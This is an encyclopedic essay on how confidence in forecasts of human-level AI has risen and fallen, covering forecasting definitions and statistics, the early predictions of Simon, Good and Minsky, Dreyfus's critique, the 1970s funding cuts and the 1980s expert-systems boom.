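# Cycles of confidence in forecasts of near-term transformative AI, and their social causes

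## What the forecasts are about and how confidence in them is measured

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) are as old as AI research, which most accounts date to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Since then, researchers, futurists, company leaders and the public have several times come to expect machines with the full range of human mental abilities within years or a few decades, then lost that confidence. Some of these downturns became "AI winters", years in which research funding also shrank. People who study technology have described such swings in several ways, including the hype cycle (a curve of enthusiasm, disappointment and partial recovery) and the sociology of expectations, which treats a forecast as something that attracts money and people. Both depend on records of who expected what, and when.

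The record of these forecasts is hard to interpret. Forecasters have used several names for the event they had in mind, and some of those names have referred to more than one event. A person can also be confident about the arrival of AI in one way but not in another.

### The events

The most common name for the AI being forecast is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition beyond AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use the term mainly for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Davidson's stricter definition, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.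 In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercial system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

Surveys of researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they define it differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone puts the machines to use. An older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, used the term for machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2024 definition is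 much stricter, so the dates from the two surveys are forecasts of different events.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the definition depends on an AI's effects, it includes a narrow system that remakes the economy but excludes a more capable one that is never used outside a laboratory. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that forecasting beyond it fails. The closest measurable concept in current work is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research and so speeds up its own development. Forecasters also use nearer milestones. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concerns the "automated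 coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

People who agree about the technology can still expect these events to happen many years apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

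One pair of forecasts shows how much the definition can do by itself. Metaculus, a public website that pools its users' forecasts, has long run two questions side by side. For "weakly general" AI, Metaculus (2023) asks for a single system that meets criteria a typical college-educated person could easily satisfy. One of them is a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. For "general" AI the test is a two-hour adversarial one with images and audio as well as text, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. In October 2026 the users of Metaculus gave a median of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Much the same community, on the same site and the same day,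 thus gave dates more than three years apart. (The pools were not identical: about 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other.)

The questions don't form a single scale of difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the harder question's criteria include robotic skills, which an excellent remote worker doesn't need, but omit the ability to pursue long projects, which such a worker does need. A machine might meet the criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Forecasts also depend on wording. Grace and colleagues got a median of 2047 when they asked about "every task" and 2116 when they asked about "all occupations".

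### Three senses of confidence

A forecaster's full timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, but most reports give only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Confidence in near-term AI can mean an early median, a high probability of arrival by a fixed date, or a narrow distribution, with most of the probability within a few years.

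The three measures can move in different directions within a single set of answers. In February 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By October 2026 the median had moved seven months later, to November 2030, so on that measure confidence had slipped a little. But the middle half had narrowed from eleven and a half years to eight and a half, and now ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The probability of arrival by March 2028 had fallen to 25%, while the probability of arrival by October 2036 had risen to 75%, so whether confidence rose or fell on this measure depends on the date chosen.

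A headline median may also depend on a condition that readers miss. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is inexact because medians from a whole panel do not multiply exactly. The experts were also forecasting whether panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as whether it exists.

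A broad pooled distribution could come from people who are each very unsure, or from people who are each quite sure but disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each made up about half of the variation in expert forecasts. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues estimated the average opinion more precisely than the previous year's because it had about four times as many respondents. Their individual predictions had not converged, and a larger sample does not make anyone surer of the future. The pooled distribution also depends on how the analyst fits a continuous distribution to the few points each respondent supplies and then combines the results, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

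### Four kinds of record

For the early decades, most of the evidence consists of isolated public statements. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, lists the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction of the same year that an "ultraintelligent" machine would exist by 2000. Such statements give a date but usually no probability or range, so treating the date as a median is a guess. Colleagues who thought the claims foolish may have left no record of their views. The speakers also seldom make later predictions that can be compared with their first. FutureSearch remarks in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them.

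One-off surveys collect forecasts from many people at once, but the results depend heavily on who is asked. At a 2011 meeting of AGI researchers, nearly half of 60 participants expected AGI before 2030. In a survey the Future of Humanity Institute ran at a conference on the impacts of AGI the same year, the median for human-level AI was 2050. These two groups are hard to compare because they answered different questions. In early 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked three groups the same question about HLMI. Non-experts, recruited from the readers of an online article, gave it a 90% chance by 2060, while AI experts gave the same chance by 2109 and robotics experts by 2118. If someone had surveyed only the readers one year and only the experts the next, confidence would have appeared to collapse.

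Repeated surveys reduce this problem but do not remove it. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, put very similar questions to a new sample each time, and in 2023 recruited from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues report that the wider recruitment had no notable effect on opinion, but surveys of new samples cannot show which individuals changed their minds. LEAP can, because it questions the same panel repeatedly; the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year programme. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts on the panel raised their average forecast of AI's social impact in 2040 by 0.20 points on a scale that runs to 10. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered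 theirs by more than a point.

A standing question on a forecasting platform gives the most continuous record, and anyone may join or leave at any time. The number of forecasters on the Metaculus question about general AI rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 that August and about 1,900 in October 2026. Newcomers can change the median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasters say 2040 and 40 say 2030, so the median is 2040. If 30 enthusiasts join and all say 2030, that makes 70 out of 130, and the median moves to 2030.

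For this reason, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows named individuals who had each published at least two forecasts. This solves the problem of a changing pool, but the sample is only about a dozen people who like to publish forecasts. The post's author also had to decide whether their definitions were close enough and guess at some of their ranges.

### Why median dates recede

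Suppose AGI has the same chance, *p*, of arriving each year, and a forecaster who knows *p* has a median arrival date ten years away. The probability of ten years without AGI, (1 − *p*)¹⁰, must then equal one half, so *p* is about 6.7%. At the start of 2026, her median date is the start of 2036.

A year passes without AGI. She has learned nothing about *p*, which is still 6.7%, so her median wait is still ten years and her median date is now the start of 2037. After ten such years, her median date will be the start of 2046. Someone reading her past statements would see that she always put AGI a decade away, even though she made no error and never changed her view of the technology.

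Her probability for a fixed date behaves differently. At the start of 2026 she gives AGI a 50% chance of arrival by the start of 2036. A year later there are two possibilities. With a chance of 6.7% AGI has arrived, and her probability is 100%. With a chance of 93.3% it has not, nine years remain, and her probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁹, or 46.4%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

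0.067 × 100% + 0.933 × 46.4% = 50%.

A forecaster who revises her probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for taking in evidence, and who assigns sensible chances to what may happen can't say in advance that her probability will on average go up or down. Theorists call such beliefs a martingale, as in *Divisible Updating*, a paper in economic theory. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst treats beliefs that change predictably as violating this property. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derive a related result in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, which can be used to test whether forecasters revise too much.

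The rule concerns the average over both outcomes, and the history of AI forecasting so far contains only one of them. As long as AGI has not arrived, even the probability for a fixed date should fall in the absence of other news, here from 50% to 46.4% in a year. The rule does not apply to median dates, which is easy to forget. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks median dates and remarks that Bayesians should not be able to predict the direction of their updates, which is true of probabilities but not of medians. A participant in the online discussion *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?* reasoned similarly. In 2015 he expected AGI in about 2025. He had since moved to about 2030, and concluded that on this pattern he should expect to end up a few years later still. But a slip of five years over five or more years without AGI is no larger than the constant-chance model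 predicts, so it needs no correction.

How fast the median date should recede depends on the shape of the distribution. If arrival is equally likely at any moment in the next twenty years and certain by the end of them, an uneventful year moves the median date out by six months. If the yearly chance is constant but unknown, the median date moves out by more than a year for each year that passes, because each year without arrival is evidence that the chance is low. Davidson builds his model on this idea. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the estimated chance starts at 1 in 100 per year and, after a hundred years without success, has fallen to 1 in 200. The median wait grows from 99 years to 199, so the median date moves out two years for every year that passes.

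Other evidence can outweigh all this. Davidson also counts attempts by computing power or research effort instead of calendar years. Both grow quickly, so each coming year contains more attempts than the last. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% on calendar years to 8% on researcher-years and 15% on computing power. The Metaculus figures above show a similar net effect. In the twenty months between February 2025 and October 2026, the median date moved seven months later, so the median wait shrank from about five years to four. With a constant yearly chance of AGI, it would have stayed at five. Either the forecasters saw something that made them expect AGI sooner, or different people were answering.

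The main episodes are these, with "earlier" and "later" referring to the expected dates.

| Period | Who forecast | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1973 | Founders of AI research | Early dates, then doubt |
| 1980s | Builders and funders of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) | Hopes up, then down |
| 1980s–2012 | Writers on the singularity | Confident dates, then the first audits |
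| 2016–2024 | Surveyed researchers, Metaculus users | Earlier |
| 2025 | Metaculus users, most of the individuals with repeated forecasts | Later |
| 2026 | Individuals with repeated forecasts, the AI Futures Project | Earlier |

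## The founders' forecasts, 1956 to 1973

Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good made the best-known early forecasts of human-level AI. Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, and Minsky were among the founders of AI research in the United States. Good was a British mathematician and cryptologist. Many later accounts of their predictions rely on secondary sources. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original texts for Open Philanthropy and found that they often differed from the secondary sources. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate some of the famous predictions.

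### Simon's predictions of 1957 and 1960

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it; discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

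Only these four predictions had a deadline. Simon also expected machines to handle every kind of problem that people apply their minds to, but he said only that this would happen in "a visible future". Listeners could have concluded that he expected human-level AI within a few decades, but he did not forecast it within ten years.

Simon offered modest evidence, judging by the long extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist. One program had learned to tell the letters O and A apart, another found proofs of theorems, and a third designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. Simon warned his listeners that successful examples were "still very few". Within months the mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the society's journal. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised Bellman's view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".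 The chess prediction came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The music prediction is harder to assess because it depends on critics' opinions. Simon already knew of a "competent judge" who found a computer's compositions interesting.

Muehlhauser dates Simon's most quoted line, that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. The online chronology cited earlier dates it to 1965. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the line comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker or machine should do what it does relatively best. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

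This context softens Simon's forecast about employment but not his forecast about capability. He distinguished what machines would be able to do "technologically" from what it would pay to have them do. A firm with too few machines will still hire people for some jobs, even if machines could do all of them. The context also means he was not forecasting HLMI in the strict sense of the later surveys, which requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column on the history of computing, quotes even bolder lines of his from 1960. He expected machines that could replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". More of the population would then be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant), and fewer would be scientists and executives.

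### Good's moving date

Good dated much the same event several times, which few other early forecasters did. The table gives four of his statements, from Muehlhauser's collection.

| Year | Event | Expected date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) | 20 years |
| 1962 | A machine at the level of "the baby Newton", which then designs a better one | 1978 | 16 years |
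| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More probable than not by the end of the century | Up to 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 years |

In 1959, Good estimated that an artificial brain would take twenty years if it was built within a century at all, which he considered "odds on". If that meant a 60% chance, and twenty years was his median, his unconditional chance of an artificial brain by 1979 was about 30%. His 1965 statement that arrival by 2000 was more probable than not does not necessarily mean he had moved his forecast later than 1978, since anyone with a median of 1978 would agree with it.

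Good's clear retreat came between 1962 and 1970, when his forecast date moved sixteen years later. The events he forecast in those two years are close enough to compare, since both involve a machine that outdoes its designers. With a known, constant yearly chance, the date would have moved only eight years. Instead it moved two years for each year that passed, as in the earlier example where the forecaster has to estimate that chance. Nothing shows that Good reasoned this way, but he lost more confidence than the passing of time alone would explain.

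### Minsky and the *Life* article

In 1961, Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He was 33 and lived until 2016. By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, or by the mid-1990s if a generation is 25 or 30 years.

A much more extreme forecast is often attributed to Minsky. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human, and that it would reach genius level within a few months after that. According to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky denied having said this as soon as he saw it and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert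 Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that his group had never demonstrated anything to Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

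This makes the article poor evidence, so the 1967 text is safer to quote. Still, the article's weakness does not show that Minsky was cautious in 1970. He later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years" of hard work. But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, or of McCarthy giving anything like it before 1977. A forecast of three to eight years would also fit within the "generation" of the 1967 text.

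### What other researchers expected

Most early publications on AI contained no dated forecasts, and sceptics may have seen little reason to write about the subject, but some of the disagreement was published. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false because it was static. Minsky added that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might conceivably be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, although he doubted it. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, was unconvinced and asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

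The earliest known survey dates from 1972. The Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years (the figures total 101% because of rounding). The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. If the answers in that band were evenly spread, the median would be about 2014, twenty years after Good's date of 1994.

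Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, take the survey as a hint that experts who publish predictions differ from the rest of their field. It can be little more than a hint, because the respondents did not state how sure they were and nobody had asked a similar group the same question in 1960. Simon's ten years had also run out by 1972, so the survey may have been taken after optimism in the field had already declined. Even so, the optimism was not confined to a few famous names, since more than a quarter of the respondents wrongly expected human-level machines within twenty years.

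### Why the optimism looked reasonable

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference rested on a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The organisers, who included McCarthy, Minsky and the information theorist Claude Shannon, thought ten people might make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction or self-improving machines.

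Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge this plan as an informed reader would have in 1955, and found it plausible. Its organisers had a record of reducing complicated problems to simple models and then building machines that worked. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so it seemed natural that parsing an English sentence, which any child can manage, would be no harder. Researchers had not yet recognised Moravec's paradox, that perception and movement demand far more computation than formal reasoning does. But there were already grounds for doubt. The IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who thought such computers could become intelligent had to assume that the brain wastes most of its processing. The formal models may also have succeeded only because researchers had begun with the easy problems.

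The first programs encouraged the optimists. Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion. Both tasks have explicit rules and a clear test of success, and a program can do well at them without any other knowledge.

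Many researchers nevertheless thought such results would generalise, mainly because of chess. According to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. On that theory, Simon's chess prediction was close to a prediction of general intelligence. Deep Blue eventually fulfilled the prediction, but it could do nothing except play chess, which contradicted the theory.

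Sceptics also had less evidence than they would today. Governments paid for long-range forecasting at institutes such as RAND, and the best-known research on how badly experts forecast would not appear for decades. Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed Simon and Minsky if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the question at the time, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have been closer to the sceptics' view.

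### Dreyfus, Shannon and the field's reply

The fullest early critique came from inside RAND. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, through a brother who worked there, to evaluate its AI programme. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared Simon's 1957 predictions with what programs had since achieved. He found a recurring pattern of quick success on simple tasks, followed by large claims and then unexpected difficulty. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, had predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Dreyfus noted that he was judging the field only by its own members' expectations.

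Dreyfus's explanation starts with how people play chess. A player notices that an opponent's rook is undefended and only then works through the possible moves. A computer can do the second step, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but he argued that noticing the rook depends on "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of the whole board. People can also tell what is essential to a problem, and can leave an ambiguity unresolved until the context settles it. Dreyfus argued that no program for a digital computer could do any of these things.

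Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by how much they need these abilities. Rote association and simple formal systems, such as tic-tac-toe or elementary logic, don't need them, and almost all the successes had come in these areas. Everyday language and the recognition of varied patterns depend on them entirely. Chess is formal too, but it has so many possible continuations that a player needs these abilities in practice. So success with logic was no evidence that success with language would follow. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

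The report made claims about both the methods of the day and digital computers in general. Ten years of stalled programs were good evidence that existing methods would not soon produce human-level AI, but much weaker evidence that "the boundary is near" for any digital computer, or that further progress required an entirely different kind of machine.

Dreyfus cited Shannon as the only researcher who understood the difficulty, but he overstated Shannon's claim. Shannon had suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition "may require" a different type of computer, and Dreyfus presented this as a necessity. In 1963 Shannon, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming (programs guided by rules of thumb) over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if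 they ever came.

According to Brey, Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's report. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert wrote the longest reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a draft memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He denied that the field was stagnating and accused Dreyfus of getting almost all his facts wrong. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the present, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, the boundary Dreyfus had called near had not been near. If it wasn't, the boundary lay beyond the ability of most human players, and "near" meant very little.

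Papert also defended Simon against the charge of hiding his difficulties. He was right on this point, since Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the existing chess programs mediocre in print in early 1963, and Dreyfus himself quoted them. But Papert was writing two months after Simon's deadline for a computer to become chess champion, and no computer had done so.

Papert's best argument was that Dreyfus had never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran one of the chess programs in Dreyfus's report. Papert's answer to the charge of stagnation is less convincing. He argued that a mature field moves from building whole machines to solving specialised problems, and that amateurs mistake this for stagnation. That can happen, but a stagnant field may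 look the same from outside.

Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of the methods of the 1960s were largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers often misrepresented them. Muehlhauser concedes that he read Dreyfus's report knowing how the next fifty years turned out. Armstrong and colleagues also admire the report, but think a reader in 1965 would have had good grounds to doubt an outsider whose case rested mainly on his own judgement. Dreyfus predicted the following decade well, but they fault him for pushing his conclusions too far, since digital computers can now beat every human at chess and translate most texts understandably.

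### Loss of belief and loss of funds

In machine translation, researchers lost confidence before government agencies stopped funding the work. Early progress had convinced many of them that a working system would come soon. Around 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had reviewed the field, called this an illusion, because the problems they had solved quickly were the simplest ones. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, considered the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". His laboratory at Harvard stopped its work on Russian to study English syntax. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research in the preceding decade. They stopped only after 1966, when a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA reported that machines could not translate general scientific text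 and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

The cuts of 1973 were less directly connected to anyone's forecasts. In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. He supported work on industrial automation and on the brain, but opposed funding attempts to combine the two into a general science of machine intelligence. By one account that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. According to Communications of the ACM, however, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

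American AI depended heavily on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on it than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, which did not have to compete formally for it or promise particular results. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work with no direct military purpose, and ARPA became DARPA. Congress did this because, in the Vietnam era, it feared that the military had too much power over university research. Laboratories could lose ARPA money under this rule regardless of how credible their predictions seemed.

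Historians disagree about whether these events amount to an AI winter. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig date "a dose of reality" to 1966 through 1973. They also point to a 1969 book by Minsky and Papert on the limits of simple neural networks, after which research money for such networks almost disappeared. Other writers date the start of the winter to about 1973. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field at the time, calls the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

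*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that membership of the main special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 to 3,500 between 1973 and mid-1978, supposedly the worst of the winter. Its parent society of computing professionals grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. The paper suggests that the story of a winter comes from the few elite laboratories that had relied on DARPA, whose researchers were the most likely to give keynote lectures and write memoirs. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the winter metaphor because AI is a bundle of applications that kept developing while trust and funding fell, and because the metaphor implies that the pattern must repeat like the seasons.

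The membership figures are good evidence that the research community did not shrink, but poor evidence of what its members forecast, because people could join without expecting human-level AI. Some worked in other fields and only thought AI might be useful there. Expectations could therefore fall while the field grew, and most accounts agree that they did. When Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, he found it in a state of "explosive growth", and general intelligence did not seem far off. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

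McCarthy's expectations changed too. He founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that he expected the work to take "five to 500 years".

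## The expert systems boom of the 1980s

In the early 1980s companies and governments began to spend heavily on AI, and the popular press began covering it again, but hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI. Simon's deadline for machines that could do any human work passed in 1980. That same year a commercial program called R1 went into regular use, and because of it firms began to believe that AI could be profitable. The failure of the old forecasts doesn't seem to have put investors off the new product.

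### Expert systems and R1

An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a narrow kind of problem. Its knowledge base holds rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and its inference engine works out which rules apply to the case at hand. The engine can reason forwards from the facts to their consequences, or backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. Because the engine is separate from the rules, programmers can reuse it. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum's group built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then extracted its inference engine to make Emycin, an empty "shell" that could hold rules about other subjects.

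*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how "knowledge engineers" developed the rules for expert systems. They interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional. This was a claim of human-level performance in one narrow field at a time, whereas early researchers had hoped to find methods of reasoning that would work in any field.

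John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, later renamed XCON, for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made minicomputers. Customers chose the parts of a VAX computer from a long list, and some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. R1 worked out what to add or replace, then drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components fitted together, as McDermott explains in *The Formative Years*. Technical editors had done this by hand and could not keep up. Ordinary software had not managed it either. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, the company had already tried many times to automate the job and failed.

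By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes. DEC publicised a similar figure, but according to Communications of the ACM, that figure also included savings from a related system. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the saving at $25 million. Either sum would have impressed other manufacturers, and Polit thought R1's success had made AI a more legitimate subject for industry.

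But R1 was a poor guide to how much other expert systems would save. DuPont had 100 of them in use by about 1988 and saved an estimated $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 per system. R1's reported savings were 250 to 400 times that average.

Estimates of the boom's size depend on what is counted. Russell and Norvig write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but their figures include robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives a typical estimate of about $1 billion invested in 1985 alone. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a writer who dealt with AI vendors in the 1980s recalls that the expert systems business never became very large and got more attention than it deserved. These accounts are compatible if much of the money was invested in the hope of future sales.

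### The Fifth Generation and its rivals

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers", including some that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum, who co-founded three AI companies, campaigned to present the project as an economic threat to the United States. He warned that unless the government invested massively in expert systems, Japan would overtake American computing as it had overtaken American makers of televisions and motorcycles. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

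Several governments responded. Britain's Alvey programme restored the AI funding that had ended after the Lighthill report, and Europe set up ESPRIT, a joint research initiative. In the United States, DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military applications, with a self-driving land vehicle as a test case. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. This was a confident technical forecast, testable within a few years, but it did not concern human-level AI.

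The American response also included the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of private companies. It housed the most ambitious project of the period, Douglas Lenat's Cyc, which attempted to write down everyday knowledge instead of a specialist's. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which he expected the system to learn everything else by reading books and newspapers. According to Communications of the ACM, the consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million. That is more than $250,000 per person-year, high enough to suggest that the figure may be the budget of the whole consortium. If 400 people had worked on Cyc full time, Lenat's estimate implied that the system would be able to teach itself after about five years.

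### Caution near the peak

Senior researchers expressed unease publicly well before the funding ran out. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* magazine, "We're being whipsawed by our history." He explained that when funding was scarce, researchers had become locked into ever greater exaggeration. Now that AI was fashionable, he feared romantic expectations and another great disappointment.

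The term "AI winter" entered public debate two years later, at a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote R1), asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Strategic Computing vehicles would not roll, the Fifth Generation and every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said that "some" called this the AI winter, so he did not claim to have coined the phrase. He thought it was unlikely to happen, even in a milder form.

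Wikipedia's *AI winter* article credits the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky. Schank spoke, but Minsky was not on the panel. Both expressed similar doubts in *Fortune* that year, arguing that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical.

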